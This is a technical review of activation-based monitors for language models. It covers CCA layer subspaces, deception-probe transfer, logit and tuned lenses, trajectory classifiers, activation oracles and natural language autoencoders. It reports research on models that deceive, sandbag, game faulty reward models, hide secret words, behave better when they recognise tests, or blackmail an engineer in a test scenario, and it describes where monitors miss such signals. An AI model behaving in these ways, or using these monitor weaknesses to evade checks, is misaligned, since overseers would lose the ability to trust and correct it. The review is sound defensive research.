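1. Run many unlabelled texts through the model and record one activation per text at each layer, $h_a$ and $h_b$.
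2. Use CCA to find pairs of directions, one in each layer, with canonical correlations $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$
3. Keep the top $k$ pairs as the columns of $U$ and $V$, and project each text onto them: $z=[U^\top(h_a-\mu_a);\,V^\top(h_b-\mu_b)]$, where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the layers' averages.
4. Train a probe on $z$ with the labelled examples.

With 50 pairs and a width of 4,096, the probe fits 101 parameters to the labels, compared with 8,193 for a concatenation probe on the same two layers. CCA needs tens of thousands of texts at this width, but they are easy to collect because they don't need labels.

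A concatenation probe could learn any weights that the CCA monitor learns, because rescaling, projection and logistic regression combine into one weight vector on the raw activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) makes the same point about the single-layer hallucination detector it describes. The subspace therefore helps only if the directions it rules out are worse than the ones it keeps.

Generalized CCA extends the method to many layers. In one common version, $X_\ell$ holds the centred activations of $n$ texts at layer $\ell$, and the method looks for $k$ shared scores per text, collected in a matrix $G$, that every layer can predict well:

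$$\min_{G,\,W_1,\dots,W_L}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert G-X_\ell W_\ell\rVert_F^2,\qquad G^\top G=I .$$

The columns of $G$ are the top eigenvectors of $\sum_\ell X_\ell(X_\ell^\top X_\ell)^{-1}X_\ell^\top$. Each eigenvalue is the sum over layers of $R^2$, the share of the score's variance that the layer can predict linearly. For a new text, the monitor averages the layers' predictions $W_\ell^\top h_\ell$ and passes the resulting $k$ numbers to a probe.

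This method favours properties that the model represents at every depth. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each can predict a text's topic with an $R^2$ of 0.99, for a total of 59.4. A danger signal with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in the 15 middle layers and 0.2 in the other 45 would total only 21. Topic, language, length and many other properties could rank above the danger signal, even though the middle layers represent it quite clearly.

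### When the projection loses little

Kakade and Foster (2007), in *Multi-View Regression via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, worked out when discarding weakly shared directions is safe. Let $f$ be the best linear predictor of the label from both views, and $f_a$ and $f_b$ the best from each view alone. The multi-view condition is

$$\text{loss}(f_a)-\text{loss}(f)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{loss}(f_b)-\text{loss}(f)\le\varepsilon ,$$

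where the loss is the mean squared error. Each view has to predict the label almost as well alone as the two do together, though none of the predictions needs to be good.

The reasoning is that a direction can't be both useful for the label and absent from the other view, because the other view would then predict worse. Kakade and Foster make this precise. If $\beta_i$ is the weight that the best single-view predictor gives to canonical direction $i$, scaled to a variance of 1, then

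$$\sum_i(1-\rho_i)\,\beta_i^2\le4\varepsilon .$$

For a label with variance 1, direction $i$ explains a fraction $\beta_i^2$ of that variance. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a direction with canonical correlation 0.2 can explain at most 5% of the variance.

Foster and colleagues use this to bound how much the projection can reduce a view's $R^2$. Keeping only directions with a canonical correlation of at least $c$ lowers it by at most $4\varepsilon/(1-c)$, which is 0.08 when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $c=0.5$. *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-View Learning* extends the argument from squared error to other strictly convex losses.

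What the operator gains is a smaller need for labels. Kakade and Foster's preferred method keeps every direction but multiplies its estimated weight by $\rho_i$. With $n$ labelled examples, its expected loss exceeds that of the best single-view predictor by at most

$$4\varepsilon+\frac{\sum_i\rho_i^2}{n} .$$

The sum $\sum_i\rho_i^2$ acts as the effective number of dimensions. If it is 50, then 1,000 labels and $\varepsilon=0.01$ give a bound of 0.09.

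The condition also implies that a second layer adds almost nothing to accuracy, since $\varepsilon$ measures how much better both layers together predict than one alone. LayerMix's neighbouring layers probably satisfy the condition for this reason. An operator who wants independent evidence from two layers therefore needs the condition to fail. The guarantees also assume that the test data resemble the training data, so they don't ensure that the chosen subspace will transfer.

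### Layers as views of the same text

Kakade and Foster's examples of views include photographs from different angles, a video and its soundtrack, and a document and its translation. In each pair, most of the irrelevant detail differs. A French translation makes the same claims as the original document but shares few of its words, so CCA on many such pairs would tend to keep meaning and discard vocabulary.

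Layers of one model are much less distinct, because the model computes each layer from the one before. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted the best linear map from each layer's activations to the next layer's in several families of language models. The map explained about 99% of the variance, partly because each layer adds an update to the residual stream and the rest carries over unchanged. When they predicted only the update, the fit was considerably worse.

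If one layer were an exact, invertible linear function of another, every canonical correlation would be 1. The multi-view condition would hold with $\varepsilon=0$, but CCA would give no basis for discarding any dimensions. At a width of 4,096, the effective number of dimensions would be 4,096, and the bound with 1,000 labels would be 4.1, more than four times the variance of the label. Real neighbouring layers aren't quite this extreme, and the 1% of variance that one layer doesn't explain in the other could contain much of a danger signal, since such signals can have very little variance.

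Foster and colleagues give a second guarantee, for views that are uncorrelated once we know some hidden state, such as the identity of the object in two photographs. If each view is informative about every part of a hidden state with $k$ dimensions, projecting onto $k$ canonical directions loses nothing. But for two neighbouring layers, the hidden state would have to include nearly everything that one passes to the other, so $k$ would be almost as large as the layer's width.

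Distant layers have lower canonical correlations, so CCA would discard more. It would keep what the model represents at both depths, which may not include the signal a monitor needs. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that directions separating true from false statements emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. With one early and one late layer as the views, CCA could discard the signal for false reasoning because the early layer doesn't yet represent it.

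*Layer-Wise Multi-View Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) provides a precedent for using layers as views, pairing a translation model's top encoder layer with an intermediate one. However, it trains the whole model to make good and consistent predictions from both, so the layers can develop complementary information, whereas a monitor has to use the layers as they are.

An operator could create more distinct views by changing the text instead of the layer. The model could process each exchange in two languages or two writing styles, and CCA could compare the activations at one layer. CCA would tend to discard style, which would vary between the views, but it would still keep topic. Discarding style might help with the style changes that caused deception probes to fail in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*.

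### A shared topic and a weakly shared danger signal

A toy example shows how the top canonical direction can miss the danger altogether. Suppose that each of two layers has two features. The first is the text's topic, which is identical in both layers and unrelated to danger. The second is a danger signal, $x_\ell=0.75\,y+e_\ell$, where $y$ is 1 for dangerous texts and −1 for harmless ones, half the texts are dangerous, and the noise $e_\ell$ has variance 1 and is independent between layers. The covariances are

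$$\Sigma_{XX}=\Sigma_{YY}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5625\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{XY}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5625\end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitening turns the diagonal of $\Sigma_{XY}$ into 1 and $0.5625/1.5625=0.36$, so the first canonical direction is topic. A probe restricted to that direction has an AUROC of 0.5. An ordinary probe would reach 0.856 on either layer and 0.933 on the average of the two.

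Checking the multi-view condition gives a warning in this case. One layer predicts the label with an $R^2$ of 0.36 and both layers together reach 0.53, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.17. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bound on the loss is 1.36, which is too large to guarantee anything.

More generally, if the layers' errors correlate at $r$, a share $\pi$ of the texts is dangerous and the classes are $d'$ apart, the danger signal's canonical correlation is

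$$\rho=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)d'^2+r}{\pi(1-\pi)d'^2+1} .$$

With $r=0.9$ instead of 0, the canonical correlation in the example would be 0.94, and a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the danger signal. But averaging two layers with such similar errors barely helps. CCA therefore tends to discard the danger signal exactly when a second layer would help most.

Unlabelled traffic makes this worse because it contains few dangerous texts. If one text in 10,000 is dangerous, the first term almost disappears and $\rho \approx r$. The correlation then measures only how much noise the layers share along that direction. An operator could run CCA on a collection with more dangerous texts, but assembling one requires something close to labels.

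Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, use CCA in the opposite way. They study what a medical model learns from raw data beyond an expert's summary, such as an outline of the blood vessels in an X-ray image. Their method removes directions that correlate strongly with the summary and keeps those that correlate weakly. In their toy example, four features correlate with the summary at 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and any cutoff between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two and keeps the others. Removing every correlated direction would have discarded all four.

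For the two layers described above, this would remove topic and leave the danger signal. It could suit a monitor whose probes tend to learn topic as a shortcut. But in a real model, the weakly shared directions also contain everything the intervening layers added or erased, most of it irrelevant to danger, so the probe would still need enough labels to find the danger signal among them.

### CCA with labels gives Fisher's discriminant

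Another way to keep the danger signal is to use the labels as the second view. Let $y$ be 1 for dangerous texts and 0 for harmless ones, $\delta$ the difference between the classes' average activations, and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance of activations within a class. The covariance between the activations and the label is $\pi(1-\pi)\delta$, so the canonical direction is proportional to

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \Sigma_{XX}=\Sigma_w+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

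The second part of $\Sigma_{XX}$ changes only the length of the result, which leaves

$$w\propto\Sigma_w^{-1}\delta .$$

This is Fisher's discriminant, which Guo and colleagues used to weight layers. A single label has one dimension, so CCA finds only one direction, and the subspace is an ordinary linear probe. With labels for honest answers and five kinds of lie, CCA would find up to five directions, but these would separate the kinds of lie the operator already knows about.

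The squared canonical correlation is $\pi(1-\pi)d'^2/(1+\pi(1-\pi)d'^2)$, with $d'^2=\delta^\top\Sigma_w^{-1}\delta$. For $d'=2$, it is 0.5 when half the texts are dangerous and 0.0004 when one in 10,000 is. The probe has the same AUROC in both cases, so a low correlation with a rare label doesn't mean that a direction is a poor detector.

The formula also requires an invertible $\Sigma_w$, which takes more examples than dimensions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) has fewer examples than the 2,304 dimensions of its activations, so it reduces the activations to 200 principal components before applying the formula.

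### A test on image models

The closest test of a CCA subspace as input to a classifier comes from image recognition. In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) applied CCA to the activations of two image models, then trained a linear classifier on one model's projected activations. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a medium-sized model's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 73.1% when CCA halved its 768 dimensions. Keeping the same number of principal components instead gave 68.4%. They attribute the gain to agreement between the models, which they think picks out meaningful features.

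Their other results suggest a simpler explanation. Whitening probably made the classifier easier to train in the fixed number of steps. When the partner model is at least as wide, CCA keeps all 768 dimensions and only whitens and rotates them. This step would not change the accuracy of a fully trained linear classifier without a penalty, but accuracy rose to 74.7%, higher than with the selected 384 dimensions. The choice of partner also hardly mattered, as the smallest model scored between 44.7% and 45.0% with four different partners, up from 34.2% without CCA. If whitening explains the gains, selecting shared directions slightly reduced accuracy. Whitened principal components would have been a fairer comparison.

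The method failed on a dataset with very unequal class sizes, where accuracy fell from 86% to 55%. Lewis and colleagues blame the imbalance, and accuracy did fall steadily as they made the training data less balanced. Whitening also hurt Lee and colleagues' hallucination probes, so an operator would need to check the whitening step before using CCA on rare dangers.

*Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) is closer in subject but uses tensor decomposition instead of CCA. It extracts factors from a language model's activations without labels, then trains simple classifiers on those factors to recognise prompts designed to get around safety training. It evaluates the method by cross-validation on one dataset, so it provides no evidence about transfer.

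### Principal components that transfer

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* gives the strongest evidence that restricting a probe to a subspace can help on new data. The probe used only layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and was trained on 231 role-playing responses, 172 of them deceptive. The researchers reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components, then searched for a subset that transferred to each test set.

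The search starts with no components. At each step, it tries adding each remaining component, trains a probe on the role-playing data with the enlarged set, and measures AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain. It keeps the component that helps most and stops when none raises AUROC by more than 0.001. Although the probe is trained only on role-playing data, the choice of components depends on labels from the test domain. To avoid an inflated score, the researchers searched on four fifths of the test data and evaluated on the rest.

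The search chose 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the test set. The table shows AUROCs for the two harder test sets.

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
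| Trained on the test domain, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the third test set, the insider-trading confirmation, the ordinary probe already did well, so there was little left to gain.

An operator couldn't use this search on a new kind of deception, because the search needs labelled examples of that kind. With about 200 such examples, the operator could train a probe directly and do slightly better, as the last row shows. The search is useful mainly because it shows that the role-playing data contained enough information to set good weights, as long as something else ruled out the misleading directions.

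It is less clear that the chosen components represent deception in general. There are about $7\times10^{15}$ ways to choose 13 components out of 100, so the search has many ways to fit one test domain. The two insider-trading test sets come from the same scenario, but the components chosen for them don't overlap. The three pairs of test sets have five overlaps in total, while random subsets of the same sizes would have about four. The search may therefore have found a separate solution for each test set.

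None of the simpler ways to choose components worked on every test set. Choosing those with the most variance worked only on the easy test set. Ranking them by their weight in the role-playing probe did about as badly as using all dimensions, so the components that probe relied on most didn't transfer. Ranking them by their weight in a probe trained on the test domain worked for the insider-trading report but scored below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the test classes well and still make the monitor worse if training on the role-playing data gives it the wrong weight.

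Selecting components with a language model required no labels from the test domain. For each component, GPT-5-mini received the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples from the role-playing data, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating it gave was 6, and the researchers kept the 19 components that received a 6 in two separate runs. One of these components contrasts denial or deflection with giving details. Another component, which contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, was rated only 3, although the search had selected it for two test sets.

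This selection closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. It also beat the 19 components with the most variance. The comparison didn't include random sets of 19 components. Those would have shown how much of the gain came from the judge's choices and how much came from leaving out the first few components, which dominated the original probe.

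Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found another way to choose a subspace without labels from the test domain. They asked Llama-3.2-3B to play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and averaged each character's activations at layer 14. They computed the principal components of these averages and trained probes on other datasets using only the first three components. Transfer improved for most pairs of different training and test sets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly, but some probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The test sets had only 22 to 201 examples. With 22 examples, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

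Researchers could test the CCA monitor in the same way. They could use unlabelled text to find directions shared between layer 15 and a more distant layer, train the monitor on the role-playing dataset, and test it on the other three. To isolate the effect of sharing, they would need to compare it with monitors that use the same number of random directions, and with monitors that use as many whitened principal components, from layer 15 alone.

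### Directions from general to specific

Whether one subspace could work for every kind of deception depends on how models represent truth. Ying and colleagues propose a "truthfulness spectrum", in which some directions separate true from false in every domain, some in several, and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain can combine all three kinds of direction, which would explain why it transfers to some domains and fails on others.

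To look for the two extremes, they trained a probe on all their domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave five general directions at right angles to one another. The first classified logical statements with 85% accuracy and insider-trading responses with 100%. They then removed the general directions, along with others that several domains shared, and trained new probes on each domain separately. These probes still performed well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

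They looked for subspaces shared by some domains but not all. To do this, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to judge statements in one domain, then retrained probes on the other domains. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own domains but transferred to only some of the rest. They also tried to account for all the transfer results at once, and in that analysis subspaces shared by three to six domains played the largest role.

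*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure of repeated removal and found 20 directions that encode deception in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. One signal spread over many noisy dimensions would also survive many removals, so these counts don't mean there are 100 kinds of deception. They do suggest that keeping only a few canonical directions could discard a lot of usable signal.

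A monitor restricted to Ying and colleagues' general directions would avoid features that work in only one domain. But they chose and tested these directions on the same domains, as they did with their combined probe. They also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. Leaving out one domain at a time while choosing the directions would show how often deception in an unseen domain evades the monitor.

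The general directions may also play little part in how the model produces its answers. Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along domain-specific directions usually raised its preference for correct answers over wrong ones slightly, while steering along a general direction lowered it. They suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones. A probe could still use such a mixture to detect lies, as long as further training doesn't move the specific directions.

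## Reading the residual stream as predictions, trajectories or text

A probe restricted to a well-chosen subspace still needs labelled examples of the danger it should detect. Most readouts need no labels, because they translate the residual stream into words that people or ordinary software can already interpret. A related method classifies the path that activations take through the layers. It also needs labels, but it seems to transfer better than single-layer probes.

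### Predictions that settle over the layers

A language model turns its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. In *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blog post on the GPT-2 model, the author applied this last step to the earlier layers too. The method is called the logit lens:

$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

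where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. It gives a set of next-token probabilities at each layer, and together these form a prediction path.

In GPT-2, the predictions usually settled gradually. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma and never reached the correct "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually already among the leading candidates. But when the text repeated a phrase about plasma, the correct word ranked first only in the very last layers. The model must have stored the word somewhere to copy it, so the lens did not show all the information the model held.

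The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it failed on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their tuned lens adds a learned translator for each layer:

$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between $p_\ell$ and the model's final prediction, so it needs no human labels. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "true" and "false", the last layer's two coordinates are their scores, and layer 10 stores these scores in the opposite order. If layer 10's vector is $(0,2)$ and we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "true" a probability of 12%, while a translator that swaps the coordinates gives it 88%.

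This training goal has a drawback for catching lies, because a perfect translator would predict the lie the model is about to output, not the truth the lie conceals. A monitor would therefore have to look for something unusual in the path as a whole.

Belrose and colleagues tried this in 2023 on prompt injections, instructions planted in a prompt to divert the model from its task. They recorded prediction paths from a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on normal prompts and fitted standard outlier detectors to those paths, without training on any attacks. The detectors separated the injected prompts almost perfectly on tasks where the attack pushed the model's accuracy well below chance, and less well where the attack only partly worked. But an outlier detector may also flag harmless requests of a new kind, so the method is better suited to a model that performs one narrow task than to a general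 assistant.

### Words the model is disposed to say later

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) extends the logit lens from the next token to everything the model might write afterwards. Its Jacobian lens measures how a small change to an activation at token $t$ would change the last layer at that token and all later ones, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

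$$J_\ell=\big\langle\,\partial h_{L,u}/\partial h_{\ell,t}\,\big\rangle_{u\ge t},\qquad p_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $u$ is token $t$ or any later one, and the angle brackets stand for the average.

Averaging over many contexts identifies words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not they appear in the current answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. During some safety tests, the readout included "fake" and "fictional". In a model organism trained to get high scores from faulty reward models (the systems that score answers during training), it included "reward" and "bias".

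These examples are encouraging for monitoring, but they don't establish a detection rate. The lens ranks single tokens, so a danger that takes several words to describe may not show up clearly. Roughly the first third of the layers give noisy readouts, and the last few mostly show the next token. Most of the model's features also lie outside the set the lens picks out. When that set was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. A harmful habit that needs no deliberate reasoning might therefore leave little trace in the readout.

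A later version, the J++ lens, gives less weight to kinds of activations that produce poor readouts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. The lens still applies one linear map per layer and leaves combining the layers to the user.

### Classifying the path itself

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, skip the translation into words and train a classifier on how the activations change from layer to layer. The task is to recognise correct answers to multiple-choice questions:

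1. Append a candidate answer to the question and run the model on the combined text.
2. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, compute the displacement $d_{t,\ell}=h_{t,\ell+1}-h_{t,\ell}$, which is the update that the layer adds to the residual stream.
3. Put the displacements in one long sequence, with all the layers of the first token followed by all the layers of the second, and so on.
4. Feed the sequence to an LSTM, a small network that processes one step at a time while updating a running memory. A linear classifier turns its final state into a probability that the answer is correct.

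A 100-token text in a 32-layer model gives a sequence of 3,200 steps. CLAP, by comparison, uses one token and attends over its layers.

Damirchi and colleagues chose displacements to reduce the influence of particular words, because information about those words stays in the residual stream from layer to layer. But the subtraction removes only the embedding, which together with the displacements determines every activation. The first layers compute their updates from the embedding, so the LSTM can still learn a good deal about which words the text contains.

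The researchers first tried simple measures of the path, such as the length of each update, its change from layer to layer, and the angle between successive updates. The length of the updates worked best, but no measure worked consistently across datasets, even though they used the correct answers to look for rules.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the LSTM and a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe uses the middle layer at the answer's last token. Each row is for a different training set, and the last two columns give averages over the eight other datasets.

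| Training data | Probe, same dataset | LSTM, same dataset | Probe, other datasets | LSTM, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 75.3 | 82.2 | 70.5 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 84.0 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA (questions with a relevant fact) | 83.2 | 90.8 | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 85.1 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
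| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 88.6 | 92.5 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 81.6 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 69.3 | 66.2 | 59.2 | 64.9 |

The LSTM beats the linear probe by an average of 2.1 points on the dataset it was trained on and 5.7 points on the others. But about 89% of the lead on other datasets comes from two test sets, BoolQ and StoryCloze (which involves choosing the right ending for a story). In the other 49 combinations of training and test set, the LSTM's average lead is 0.8 points, and the linear probe does better in 26 of them. Some of the LSTM's losses exceed 10 points, though Damirchi and colleagues describe its losses as marginal.

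One BoolQ result is also odd. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%, and Llama scored 83.8% when given five worked examples. Even good transfer wouldn't normally beat training on the same dataset by about 12 points, so the ARC-trained LSTM may have picked up some regularity in how the answers are presented.

The results on Qwen2.5-14B are stronger. The LSTM led by 9–17 points on unfamiliar data, and the lead wasn't limited to StoryCloze. After training on OpenBookQA, for example, it scored 86.7% on ARC-Easy, compared with 73.0% for the probe.

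### Layers, tokens and order

The LSTM has about 4.8 million parameters and processes every token, whereas the linear probe has about 4,100 and uses one token. Damirchi and colleagues tested several variants on Llama-3.1-8B to find out which differences matter. The table shows each variant's average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
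| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| LSTM, middle layer's updates, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| LSTM, all layers' updates, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| LSTM, all layers' updates, all tokens | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| Small network that ignores order, all updates | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| LSTM, all layers' activations, all tokens | 83.6 | 76.6 |

An LSTM limited to one layer did no better than the linear probe, even though it had more parameters and used more tokens. Giving it all the layers added 8.9 and 5.6 points. This is fairly good evidence that more layers can help on new data for reasons other than a larger classifier. But the comparison puts the single layer at a slight disadvantage, because one layer's update leaves out what earlier layers added to the residual stream. An LSTM on the middle layer's full activations would have been a better test.

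A poor choice of layer doesn't explain the gap either. Damirchi and colleagues trained linear probes on each of the last 16 layers. Choosing the best one in hindsight would have raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the training set, but the LSTM led by 5.3 to 11.3 points.

The advantage of displacements over ordinary activations is less certain. Displacements did 4.3 points worse than activations after training on ARC-Challenge, about the same after ARC-Easy and 7.0 points better after OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues also trained the classifiers to detect toxic text and tested them on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements that often contain no obvious slurs. Across four models, the linear probe averaged 72.4%, the LSTM on activations 81.9% and the LSTM on displacements 82.6%. So most of the improvement over the linear probe came from giving the classifier the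 whole sequence, and little came from taking differences.

A follow-up, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), supplements these differences with the rough region of activation space and the normalised direction of the state from which each update starts. On unfamiliar reasoning benchmarks, this improved accuracy by up to 12% over the differences alone and up to 21% over single-layer probes. Typical gains are probably smaller.

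Multiple-choice questions are also easier than monitoring because the classifier only has to rank the answers to each question. Scoring all the answers to some questions too high doesn't reduce its accuracy, but it would cause a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold to raise false alarms on those questions. The benchmarks also supply the candidate answers, and Damirchi and colleagues leave testing on a model's own multi-step reasoning to future work. The toxicity test is closer to monitoring because the classifier labels each text separately.

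### Asking questions about activations

Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The question contains placeholder tokens, and the method adds each activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder:

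$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling lets one oracle handle activations from different layers, but it discards their length. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, using layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth. Each question concerns activations from only one layer, which was the middle one in the main tests.

The tests included 20 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on a model's internals. It also did better at finding hidden instructions, by 59% to 52%. These are real improvements on difficult tasks, but the oracle still got the secret word wrong about four times out of five, so its answer isn't enough evidence on its own. It also gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because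 it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

An oracle can also appear to interpret activations when it is reconstructing the original text and answering from that, in which case it would offer no more than a text classifier. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained open models scored about 5%. The oracles therefore recovered a little information that wasn't in the prompt.

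*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and token positions at once, and training it on better conversations and on text written by the target model. It predicts that the largest further gains will come from a better training task rather than from these changes.

### Explanations without questions

An operator has to know what to ask an oracle. A natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, writes a description without being asked a specific question. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

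$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim\text{AV}(h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by Claude, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text.

The descriptions can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions generated from its activations referred to a user whose first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers.

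The trained autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so they could miss signs of danger. Leaving out a signal with as little variance as Lee and colleagues' hallucination direction would barely affect the training score.

Descriptions can also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

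The descriptions also depend on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to the model organism trained to please reward models. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. Running autoencoders at both depths could help here because the two layers seem to provide different information, unlike neighbouring layers whose probes repeat the same errors.

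### Readouts as monitors

The table lists the layers each tool uses and what its training requires.

| Tool | Layers | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Any, one at a time | None |
| Tuned lens | Any, with a translator for each | The model's own predictions |
| Jacobian lens | Any, but noisy in about the first third | 1,000 ordinary prompts |
| Trajectory classifier | All | Answers labelled correct or incorrect |
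| Activation oracle | One per question, usually the middle | About a million general examples |
| Natural language autoencoder | One, usually at two thirds of the depth | Ordinary text and summaries of it |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder as a monitor for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. They sampled 50 tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged the response if the autoencoder's description of any of those tokens referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

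The flags became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and less frequent when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to produce fewer flags. The descriptions therefore seem to track something real, but the flag rates don't measure how confident the model was that it was being tested.

Sampling only 50 tokens can miss a brief signal. If awareness appears at 1% of a response's tokens, the chance of sampling at least one of those tokens is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder flagged fewer responses than a simple check of the model's written reasoning. Sampling more tokens would produce more false alarms, as repeated checks generally do.

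It would also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and can write almost 500 tokens about a single activation, so 50 descriptions could take up to 25,000 tokens. An operator would normally have to reserve it for suspicious cases or a small sample of traffic. The trajectory classifier needs much less compute. An unoptimised version adds about 16% to Llama's processing time, which is still far more than a linear probe on every layer would add.

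Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders to audit models before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly has become more urgent because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

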